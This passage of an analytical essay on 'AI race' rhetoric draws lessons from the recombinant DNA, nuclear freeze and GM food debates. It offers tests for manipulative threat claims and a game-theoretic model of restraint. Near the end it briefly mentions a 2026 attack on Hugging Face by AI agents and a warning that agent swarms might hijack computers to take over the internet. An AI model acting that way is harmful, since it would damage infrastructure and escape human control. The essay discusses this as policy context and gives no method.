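Companies that cited foreign competition to ask for looser rules were also more convincing once specialists had said that the best-known danger was unlikely. If someone had fallen ill in 1977, fear of losing business to Switzerland would probably not have been enough to loosen the rules. The lack of accidents since then supports the scientists' judgement about the risk but does not explain why officials acted when they did.

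By the mid-1980s, American politicians were openly using the race argument about biotechnology. The National Academies report quotes Senator Al Gore, who said that the country faced "serious competition from other nations" and that he was determined to keep the country in the forefront. His remark came too late to explain the changes of 1979, but it shows how far the debate had moved from the escape of germs to market leadership.

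### The nuclear freeze

In the 1970s, mostly specialists debated nuclear strategy. They argued about how many missiles each side had, how accurate the missiles were, and whether one side could destroy the other's in a surprise attack. The missile gap had shown how wrong such counts could be, but few outsiders could check them.

Randall Forsberg began as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, became an arms researcher, and set up her own institute near Boston in 1980. That year she circulated a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned to build 20,000 more within a decade. She proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

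Forsberg's case for a freeze rested partly on a technical argument that the next generation of missiles would be accurate enough to destroy missiles in their underground silos, giving each government a reason to fire first in a crisis. People could support a freeze without following that argument or deciding who was ahead. Forsberg also used the language of a race to argue for stopping, whereas most speakers who call AI a race use it to argue for speed.

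The nuclear freeze movement grew through local votes. In November 1980 the peace activist Randall Kehler and his colleagues put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. About 59 percent of voters supported it, and it won in most of the towns that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day.

Several of Reagan's officials then helped widen the audience by talking about fighting a limited nuclear war. A Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told a reporter that Americans could survive an attack by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth. Doctors toured the country describing what a single bomb would do to the city they were speaking in. By then the public was debating whether a nuclear war was likely and whether anyone could live through it, which most people found easier to judge than the accuracy of missiles.

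In March 1982 about 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed a nuclear weapons freeze. On 12 June as many as a million people marched in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. The march was the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn ten states voted on freeze measures, and all but Arizona approved them. Roughly 60 percent of voters were in favour.

These votes had no legal force over foreign policy, so the movement turned to Congress. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed another by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then the House had changed the proposal a good deal. It asked the president to negotiate a freeze that both sides could verify, and an amendment would have let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House also voted to release money for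 the MX, one of the new missiles that Forsberg wanted to stop, so many members evidently thought they could support both. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, 58 to 40.

Opponents of a nuclear freeze used a version of the race argument. Reagan said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", and his officials warned that a freeze would make it permanent. He also suggested that foreign agents were behind the freeze movement, though the FBI found that Soviet agents had tried to influence it but did not control it. Majorities in nine states still voted for a freeze, but the warning about Soviet superiority gave senators a respectable reason to vote against one.

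### Did the freeze movement change policy?

The movement did not win a freeze. Both countries kept building nuclear weapons, and American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in November 1983. Walter Mondale, who had once proposed the commission on biology, supported a freeze as the Democratic candidate for president in 1984 and lost 49 states.

The historian Lawrence Wittner nevertheless thinks the movement pushed Reagan towards arms control. Reagan proposed talks on large cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, as support for a nuclear freeze was spreading. Around the same time, he began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had taken the movement seriously as a threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election.

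Other scholars give more weight to Reagan himself, who had disliked nuclear weapons for years. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates his change of approach to the months around January 1984 and emphasises his alarm at how close the two sides might have come to war. Many of Reagan's supporters believe his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. The 1987 treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, would have been very difficult to reach without Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

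McFarlane's account is good evidence that the movement affected what the White House said and when it offered talks. The case that the movement caused the treaty is much weaker, because the treaty came four years after the House vote, and by then the protests were far smaller and the Soviet Union had a different leader.

Local opposition had a clearer effect on plans for the MX missile. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter decided to move 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Ranchers worried about land and water, and the Mormon church came out against the plan in May 1981. Reagan dropped the shelter plan that October, but the Air Force still deployed 50 MX missiles later, in existing silos in Wyoming.

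### Genetically modified food in Britain

Genetically modified (GM) crops were made with the technique that scientists had debated at Asilomar. British regulators examined them product by product, asking whether a plant might produce toxins, cause allergies or spread its new genes to wild relatives. Few shoppers took an interest at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were labelled as GM and cost less for their size. They sold well, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them over three years.

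Two events in 1996 made later trouble more likely. In March the government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of telling the public that British beef was safe. In the autumn the first American GM soya arrived, mixed with ordinary soya. A large share of processed foods contained soya, so people could not tell which products contained the GM kind. Unlike the tomato purée, the soya gave shoppers neither a choice nor a lower price.

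Monsanto, the American company that had developed the genetically modified soya, tried to win people over with an advertising campaign in the summer of 1998. It cost about £1 million and invited readers to contact the company's critics as well. That autumn Greenpeace published a leaked report by Monsanto's own pollster, who had found that public support was collapsing. The advertisements may have drawn attention to a subject people had ignored, but opposition was already growing, so they can't have caused all of it. In 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

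The event that drew most attention was a television interview in August 1998, in which Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, said that rats had grown poorly after eating GM potatoes. His institute suspended him. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him in public, and newspapers began weeks of campaigning against "Frankenstein foods". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded that his experiment was too flawed to support his claim, and no company was selling the potatoes. But the suspension had made many people think that someone was hiding a danger, and criticism of the experiment did not remove that suspicion.

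By then the public argument was about much more than toxins and allergies. People asked who controlled the food supply, who would profit and why nobody had consulted them. Prince Charles wrote that genetic modification took mankind into realms that belonged to God. Organic farmers feared pollen from nearby trial fields, and protesters pulled up the crops. Shops could respond faster than regulators. The frozen-food chain Iceland announced in early 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and most large supermarkets followed in 1999. Sales of the tomato purée had fallen sharply, and shops stopped selling it too.

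### The European halt

The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods under its main procedure between October 1998 and May 2004, though no law required the halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were better rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients, and they had enough votes to do so. The EU's scientific advisers continued to judge individual products safe.

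The halt ended after the EU adopted such rules. From April 2004 companies had to label any food with more than 0.9 percent GM material in an ingredient, and to keep records of where that material came from. These laws met the demand for choice more directly than they addressed fears about health. In May the EU approved a type of GM sweetcorn. A US complaint to the World Trade Organization a year earlier had also put pressure on European governments.

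British ministers tried to settle the debate over GM crops with evidence. They paid for large field trials, which in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects around GM beet and oilseed rape than around ordinary varieties, but more around GM maize. In a national consultation the same year, most participants opposed GM crops, though campaigners were probably more likely to take part than others. The government approved the maize in March 2004. Its maker, Bayer, abandoned the crop within weeks, saying the conditions of the approval made it uneconomic.

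Tony Blair, the prime minister, made the race argument in a 2002 speech to the Royal Society. He recalled Indian scientists telling him that Europe had "gone soft on science" and that they would overtake it. The warning did little to change the minds of shoppers, who saw no obvious benefit from Britain's lead in biotechnology when choosing food.

### How does AI compare?

These three disputes show several ways a technical worry can change as more people come to share it. They can't establish a general rule, especially since all three became famous.

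| Debate | Specialists' early worry | Local objections | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Microbes escaping from laboratories | The same danger, close to home | Faded by 1979 |
| Nuclear freeze | Missiles that reward striking first | Land and water for MX shelters | Faded after 1984 |
| GM food | Toxins, allergies and spreading genes | Pollen from trial fields | Lasted beyond 2004 |
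| Frontier AI | Machines that people cannot control | Noise, water and electricity bills | Still strong in late 2026 |

Specialists' worries carried over to the public best when people could share them without learning much science. A resident of Cambridge and an NIH official could both picture a germ escaping from a building. Forsberg likewise shared a fear of nuclear war with people who had never heard of silo-busting missiles. Specialists' tests of GM food addressed only some of shoppers' concerns, so favourable results changed few minds. The AI debate has been more like the one over GM food, since a laboratory can show that a model behaves well without reassuring anyone about jobs or electricity.

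A local dispute can reinforce the response to the original worry. In Cambridge it strengthened the safeguards that scientists had designed, because the council and the NIH were both trying to keep microbes inside a laboratory. The dispute over the MX shelters more closely resembles the data-centre backlash. Ranchers and arms-control experts opposed the project for different reasons, and the government resolved the ranchers' main complaint by moving it. Technology companies could likewise satisfy many local opponents by building data centres in remote places and paying for their own power.

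Public attention lasted longest for GM food, even though the Pusztai interview that raised it was weak evidence. Shopping kept reminding people of the subject, and supermarkets competed to reassure them. People had no such reminder of recombinant DNA once the laboratories had opened and nobody fell ill. The freeze movement lost momentum after Congress had voted and the United States and the Soviet Union were moving back towards talks, which made the danger seem less urgent. Monthly electricity bills could keep AI in the news, as food labels did for GM crops, but they would remind people more of what AI costs them than of the July break-ins or the risk of losing control.

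The rules that followed also depended on who could act without a national majority. The NIH could attach conditions to grants, a few European governments could block approvals, and supermarkets could change what they sold. The freeze movement drew larger crowds than the other two campaigns, but it needed the president, the Senate and the Soviet Union to agree. Campaigners for AI safety could make some progress without a national majority, since states can pass laws on frontier models and large customers can demand tests. But a worldwide limit on the most capable systems would need agreement between governments that regard each other as rivals.

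## How can an honest claim about a race be told from a manipulative one?

Governments that regard each other as rivals, and voters who want to restrain them, rely on other people's claims about who is ahead in AI and what each side wants. Some of these claims are true, some are honest mistakes, and some are attempts to win a contract or defeat a law. Listeners often cannot tell which is which from the wording.

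### Error, exaggeration, emphasis and manipulation

An honest speaker can be wrong. Most of the analysts who forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles for 1961 were honestly mistaken. Someone who exaggerates a danger may still believe it is real. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, describes a "long tradition of overstatement" in efforts to prepare the public for sacrifice. In 1947, for example, Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly advised President Truman to scare Americans into paying for aid to Greece and Turkey.

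A speaker can mislead people with true statements by emphasizing some facts and leaving out others. For example, China installs more industrial robots than any other country, but American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, and a speaker could mention only one of these facts. Every description leaves something out, but an omission matters if the missing fact would change a reasonable listener's mind about the policy being debated.

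Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses or undermines reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure. Race arguments can involve all three. A company can hide that it paid for an advertisement, an executive can use an argument he knows is bad, and a campaigner can call opponents pro-Chinese to make disagreement unpleasant.

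On many accounts, manipulation depends on the speaker's attitude, so whether a statement is true doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. Philosophers disagree about which attitude matters. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator offers bad reasons "disguised as good" and knows that they are bad. Keith Dowding's conditions for fair persuasion rule out appeals to reasons the speaker doesn't accept. For Michael Klenk, a manipulator need only be negligent, meaning that he doesn't care whether his method shows listeners a real reason to agree.

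Suppose an executive tells senators that China is about to build AGI. If he privately thinks this is false, he is manipulating them on all three accounts. If he has never bothered to find out, he is clearly manipulating them only on Klenk's account. If he has looked into it and is sincerely mistaken, he is not clearly manipulating them on any of the three, but he could be according to other philosophers, who ask only whether the reason he gives is bad.

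A claim can frighten people without being manipulative. A graphic warning about smoking, for example, may contain no new information and still help people respond sensibly to a real danger. Every description has to emphasise something, but that does not excuse manipulative emphasis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this excuse to that of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door, then says that some bumping was unavoidable.

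People who think the fate of the free world is at stake may feel entitled to exaggerate. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, since an interrogator might use it to find a terrorist's bomb. But many think there is always something wrong with it, so an honest method is better if one is available. An official who wants chip controls can usually present the evidence. If he exaggerates and people find out, they may also ignore his next warning.

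### The case for war in Iraq

Threat inflation can occur through any mixture of error, exaggeration, emphasis and manipulation. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied how the administration of George W. Bush argued for invading Iraq. He counted any of the following as a sign that officials were inflating a threat and not just being cautious:

- They make claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible.
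- They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with each other.
- They apply a lower standard to evidence that supports the worst case.
- They argue in a circle. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had forbidden weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Kaufmann found all four in the Iraq debate. For example, officials said nobody could deter Hussein, although an October 2002 intelligence estimate had judged him unlikely to attack the United States without provocation. An unnamed official later told ABC News that they had not been lying about Iraqi weapons and that "it was just a matter of emphasis".

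Much the same circular argument can be made about AI. Someone can infer from China's good models that its government is racing to build AGI, then use that supposed aim to dismiss the government's talk of using AI in hospitals and factories as a cover story.

Kaufmann blamed senior officials and largely cleared the intelligence agencies, which was probably too generous to the agencies. In July 2004 a Senate committee found that they had overstated most of their main judgements about Iraqi weapons, so some false claims began as intelligence errors that officials welcomed. Scholars also disagree about why public debate failed to correct the claims, and *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) sets out competing explanations.

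### Why an interest is a reason to check

If a chipmaker would call export controls useless whether or not they worked, its claim that they are useless is not evidence either way. But sales figures that others can verify are as good evidence from the company as from anyone else.

Interests also affect which claims people hear. A Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation argues that American power concentrates the benefits of ambitious foreign policies on a few groups and spreads the costs over everyone else. Those few groups have a reason to organise and warn of danger, and hardly anyone organises to argue that the danger is small. The public could then hear too many alarming claims even if every speaker were sincere. In AI, the bias can also run the other way, because companies that want to sell chips to China gain from playing the danger down.

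### Six tests

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can look for the feature that makes an attempt at influence suspicious and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Kaufmann's signs and the philosophers' accounts suggest six questions about a race claim.

1. *Does the speaker name the contest and its finish line?* Before 2002, Americans mostly debated how to stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours. The Bush administration changed the subject to a terrorist attack on the United States. People who never say which AI race they mean can make a similar switch, from AGI to market share or back, whenever one claim becomes hard to defend.
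2. *Does the speaker cite dated evidence of the rival's aims as well as its abilities?* Separate evidence for each prevents a circular argument. Dates matter because the gap between American and Chinese models is only months.
3. *Does the speaker say how uncertain the claim is?* Most estimates of a rival's strength allow a range. Someone who always gives the most frightening figure has left out the rest.
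4. *Does the remedy follow from the premise?* Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, said that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason for war that "everyone could agree on". A reason that people choose because it will sell may fit the policy badly.
5. *Does the speaker keep the premise when it is costly?* This follows from Dowding's condition. Someone who really accepts a reason will also accept it when it counts against his own business or party.
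6. *Does the speaker correct the claim when the evidence changes?* In 1999 the analyst Kenneth Pollack wrote that there was no better alternative to containing Iraq. By 2002 he was calling Hussein one of the most reckless leaders in modern history. Changing one's mind is a good sign if new facts are the reason, but the seven decisions Pollack relied on dated from 1974 to 1993, so they were already history when he held the opposite view.

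Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI arms control agreement with China, admit too little uncertainty. They state as a fact that Beijing "intends to cheat", and say the chance that a treaty would limit advanced work in autocracies is "essentially zero". They also treat China's proposal for a world AI organisation as a bid for advantage. They would presumably see a Chinese refusal to discuss rules as hostile too, so it is hard to see what China could do that would count against their view. They do better at accepting unwelcome conclusions from their premise, since they want strict controls on American exports and criticise a Republican administration for neglecting China's political aims.

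### Six claims put to the tests

People with very different views have made claims about an AI race. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited DeepSeek's models in arguing for tighter chip controls. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard, and Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project blamed Chinese propaganda for encouraging opposition to data centres. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

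| Claim | Names contest and finish | Dated evidence | States uncertainty | Remedy follows | Keeps costly premise | Corrects claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | None produced | No | Partly | Unclear | No |
| Sacks | Not in this remark | On ability only | No | Not without more evidence | Disputed | Unclear |
| Amodei | Yes | Mostly on ability | Partly | Yes, if controls hold | Partly | Unclear |
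| Bessent | Contest only | None in the post | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kelly | No | None quoted | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

If the *New Yorker*'s account is accurate, Altman's claim does worst. Kanchwala (2026) summarises that account in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. When officials asked for evidence, Altman replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of the project he described. Even if the project had existed, it would have been a reason for the government to act on AGI, but not necessarily to give OpenAI billions of dollars.

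The reported facts don't show that Altman invented the threat, as Kanchwala suggests he may have. China had published an ambitious AI plan in July 2017, and Altman could have heard rumours about it and believed them. But someone who keeps repeating a serious claim without finding the promised evidence is negligent in Klenk's sense, whatever he believes. Altman also reportedly stressed national competition when talking to officials and the need for international coordination when talking to people worried about safety. That is suspicious, but a sincere person can hold both concerns and mention whichever one suits the audience.

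Altman later called the *New Yorker* profile "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He was describing the whole article, so his comment doesn't settle what he said in 2017. OpenAI has denied a related allegation that its leaders considered getting world powers to bid against each other for its technology. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that the company called this description "ridiculous" and that former employees contradict the company's denial.

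A claim that Altman made in 2025 is much easier to assess. The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* quotes him as saying he was worried about China. He named a specific strength that others can investigate, China's ability to build computing capacity for running models. He also said that "maybe" people would find ways around export controls, which shows that he was unsure about the controls.

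Sacks had better evidence than Altman, because anyone could test R1. But R1 showed what a Chinese company could do, not whether Biden's order had slowed American ones. Critics also accuse Sacks of dropping the race premise when it is inconvenient. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that he opposed safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen controls on chip sales.

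Alexander compared AI safety laws with chip sales to China by their effect on America's lead in computing power. He estimated that a company would spend about $25 million testing a model for dangerous abilities and $25 billion or more training it. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the full cost of the proposed safety laws closer to 1 percent of training costs, and he allowed another 1 percent for likely future rules. Together, these costs would shrink an American lead of ten to one to about 9.8 to one. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two to one.

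Critics need to establish which race Sacks meant before they charge him with hypocrisy. The comparison is damaging if he meant a race to build the most capable AI, but he has usually meant a race for market share, and selling chips to China is consistent with that. His argument against safety rules would then have to show that American companies lose customers by reporting safety tests, which the quality of a Chinese model doesn't prove.

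Alexander's figures also have a weakness, because he measured the burden in computing power. A two-month wait for test results could matter more than the computing power the tests use when Chinese models are only two to eight months behind. He thought America's advantage in chips was worth one to two years.

Alexander also describes a way to check whether people apply an argument consistently. Some opponents of export controls say that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more inventive. By the same reasoning, they should welcome strict rules that leave American companies with fewer chips. Alexander says they drop the argument when he points this out. That is only his recollection, but anyone can raise the same point with them.

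Amodei was the most explicit of the six about the contest and its finish. He gave a date for the AI he expected and cost figures that others could dispute. He said much less about whether China's government wanted such a system. Transformer quotes him warning only that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

Anthropic loses little by supporting chip controls. Its decision in September 2025 to stop serving Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they were based, is better evidence of sincerity because it meant giving up paying customers. Amodei has not yet passed or failed the correction test. He could pass by explaining why Chinese companies have kept making good reasoning models despite his forecast, but not by just moving the forecast to a later date.

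The tests are unfair to slogans, as Bessent's case shows. He was writing a post on X, where readers don't expect sources, so his speeches and policies are a better guide to how carefully he reasons. Transformer noted press reports that he might lead talks with China about AI. Leading them wouldn't contradict his post, because a government can negotiate with a rival over standards it hopes to set.

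### Is opposition to data centres Chinese propaganda?

Kelly made his claim after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Transformer quotes Kelly as saying that Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push" against American data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Transformer quotes no evidence from Kelly for this, though he may have had some.

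The claim combines several others, and each needs its own evidence:

- Accounts linked to China post messages against American data centres.
- The Chinese government coordinates them.
- The messages change many Americans' minds.
- Residents' objections are therefore not worth answering.

The campaign could exist without having much effect. China would have an obvious motive, since data centres are one of America's main advantages. Investigators could look for accounts controlled by the same group, find out when they began posting and how many people they reached, and compare opinion in the places they targeted with opinion elsewhere.

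Opponents of data centres mostly give local reasons, and Georgia Power's customers could see from their own bills, without any foreign account telling them, that they were paying more. Propaganda may still have added to the anger.

Even proof that a Chinese propaganda campaign had succeeded would not show that objections to data centres are wrong. A data centre could still cause wells to run dry. The proper response to covert propaganda is to expose the accounts, but a county still has to decide whether the data centre will use too much water. Similarly, Soviet agents' attempts to influence the nuclear freeze movement did not make Forsberg's argument about accurate missiles wrong.

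### Is "fiction" a fair word?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues do better than most of the people they criticise. They specify which race they doubt and cite evidence of both China's plans and its actions. The Transformer article on their research also includes facts that count against their argument, such as the ambitions of Chinese executives, and criticises people its own main funder had supported.

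The word "fiction" is stronger than this evidence supports. In their 2025 essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke called the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative", which is easier to defend because a story can mislead by exaggerating something real. Readers who see only the word "fiction" may conclude that Chinese developers pose no competition.

Kaufmann's warning about double standards also applies to people who downplay a danger. The critics treat American executives' statements about China as sales talk but often trust Chinese planning documents, even though governments also have reasons to describe their plans selectively. The critics' evidence about what Beijing has done doesn't have this weakness.

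The critics' remedy follows only partly from their claim that China isn't racing to AGI. If the claim is true, America has less reason to hurry, but China might still refuse limits. The critics also warn that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If they are right, their claim about China could become false, so they will have to keep checking it.

### Does arms-race talk rely on racial stereotypes?

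In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race with China is "deeply racialised". She made an earlier version of the argument, under the name Mackereth, in her essay for the AI Now Institute. She gives two reasons:

- Speakers rely on the "Clash of Civilizations", an idea the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in the 1990s. It presents China and the West as separate and naturally opposed, which makes cooperation seem impossible.
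- They revive older images of Asia. Besides the old fear of a "Yellow Peril", she points to techno-Orientalism, which pictures Asian societies as technologically advanced but less than human.

Some examples fit her first point well. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance and "we — the United States and the West — do not". He described a contest between whole civilisations, although AI companies also compete within each country.

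Other examples fit less well. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". This is reckless, since the two countries are at peace, and Palantir sells to armed forces. But the sentence doesn't rely on a racial image. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has named Russia alongside China as an adversary. Americans also used much the same language about German scientists and Soviet missiles, so talk of an arms race doesn't require an Asian opponent.

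McInerney's warning is most useful for judging generalisations about national character. Alexander wrote of American technology that "every time, China has stolen the tech and made their own, better versions". There is good evidence that some Chinese companies have stolen technology and that Beijing wants to depend less on foreign suppliers. But "every time" goes well beyond that evidence and treats 1.4 billion people as if they all behaved the same way. Critics of the race story can make similar generalisations. Transformer explains part of the difference over AGI as "cultural" and quotes a scholar who finds little "epic, messianic narrative" in Chinese discussion of AI. But Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal, which sounds much like Silicon Valley.

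A reader can check whether a claim about "China" relies on a generalisation by replacing "China" with the name of whoever the evidence is about, such as the Politburo, Alibaba or the Chinese army. If the sentence becomes false or absurd, the speaker was generalising. OpenAI contrasts democratic AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", which names a political party instead of a whole country but is still inaccurate, because private companies such as DeepSeek build most of the models in question.

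Race talk also doesn't seem to eliminate public support for cooperation. About half of the Americans in the 2018 experiment supported working with China even after reading that an arms race was beginning.

### When the evidence is secret

The tests work worst when an official says the evidence is classified. Suppose the president's national security adviser announced that spies had discovered a secret Chinese superintelligence project. Outsiders couldn't examine the evidence, and the adviser could have a good reason for withholding it.

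Kaufmann shows how officials can exploit this position. The Bush administration controlled the intelligence agencies, so it could publish analyses that supported its case and hold back those that didn't. The president's authority made him more credible than independent critics, even when they had better evidence. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed satellite pictures and played recordings at the United Nations. His evidence would have seemed specific and dated to a listener, but his main conclusions were wrong.

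Secrecy can also keep a false claim from misleading the public. Altman reportedly made his claim to people who could check it against classified information, and they did not believe him. But the public first read about the episode nine years later.

Outsiders can still watch what officials do. An adviser who believed in the secret project would probably support tight chip controls and better security at American laboratories, even if donors in the industry complained. If he approved chip sales instead, that would be a reason to doubt that he believed in it, though he might be using the sales as leverage in negotiations or trying to hide what the spies had found. Outsiders can also look for disagreement among agencies. In 1961 the Army and Navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles showed that the Air Force's higher figure was not the only reasonable reading of the secret evidence.

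The government could help by publishing a range of estimates along with the dissenting views, and by letting members of the other party see the sources. Neither step is a guarantee, since members of Congress had access to the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, including its dissents, and still voted for war.

Someone can also fail these tests and still be right. In 1939 Leo Szilard had only hints that Germany was working on a bomb, but the danger was enormous and the first grant was $6,000. Weak evidence can justify a cheap, reversible step, such as paying more analysts to study Chinese data centres. Someone who wants to cancel safety laws or start an arms build-up because of a secret threat should have to show much more evidence.

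## Can rivals agree to slow down while each says it is racing?

A government that hears that China has a secret superintelligence project may start its own, even if the report is false. If China notices and starts one too, the false report will have led to a real race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen even when both governments would prefer to hold back.

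### How a claim can start a race

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A were sure B would restrain itself, A would do the same, because 4 is better than 3. If A were sure B would race, A would race too, because 2 is better than 0. A's choice therefore depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint gives A an average payoff of 4*p*. Racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

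Say A's government puts the probability that B will show restraint at 0.8. Restraint is worth 3.2 to A and racing 2.8, so A restrains itself. Then an adviser claims that B is secretly racing, and the government lowers its estimate to 0.5. Restraint is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so A races, although nothing about B has changed. When B's officials see this, they have good reason to race as well. Both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and the adviser can cite B's behaviour as proof that he was right. Returning to restraint is difficult, because a country that stops racing alone falls from 2 to 0.

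False reassurance does harm too. If the true probability that B will restrain itself is 0.5 and a diplomat persuades A's government that it is 0.8, A will restrain itself and get an average payoff of 2, instead of the 2.5 it would have got by racing. In this game, a government therefore has reason to check claims about its rival carefully, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

### What is the prize for racing alone?

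Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is assured that the other will too. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes the better-known prisoner's dilemma. When the other side holds back, racing now brings 5 rather than 4, and when the other side races, it brings 2 rather than 0. Racing is therefore better at every value of *p*, so reassurance can't persuade either side to hold back, even though both would still prefer 4 each to 2 each.

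Much of the dispute over the race frame is about the size of that prize. People who expect the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage are describing a prisoner's dilemma. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge leaks and leads are short, which would make the prize smaller. Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival might win the race, that the race might lead to war, and that people might lose control of AI altogether, which would hurt the winner as well. The last line of the table shows what happens if this danger of losing control takes one point off every outcome for a country that races.

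| Belief about a lead in AI | Lone racer gets | Each gets if both race | Restraint is at least as good if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps for a while | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| It brings lasting dominance | 5 | 2 | No value is high enough |
| It helps for a while, but racers may lose control of AI | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

Evidence that China isn't racing to AGI can change the mind of someone who thinks a lead would be temporary. But it should make no difference to someone who expects a lead to bring lasting dominance, since that person would want to race even if China did not. The two sides can therefore argue about Chinese intentions for years without resolving their disagreement.

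Real governments choose repeatedly and can punish or reward each other, which makes cooperation easier than in a game they play once. But companies make most of the decisions about AI, and the more players there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will slow down. Suppose a company will slow down only if all five of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all five will slow down is only 59 percent.

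### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

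The signatories asked for the means to slow down together, which no single company could build. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, whereas the letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause.

The break-ins earlier that month had made some executives more willing to consider slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The headline's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma implies that each laboratory would gain by speeding up, no matter what the others did. That is doubtful if a company fears its own systems, as Altman said he did after the attack on Hugging Face. Such a company may want to slow down and need only to know that its rivals will too.

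In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, so progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face worried him because a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could do far more damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

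He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

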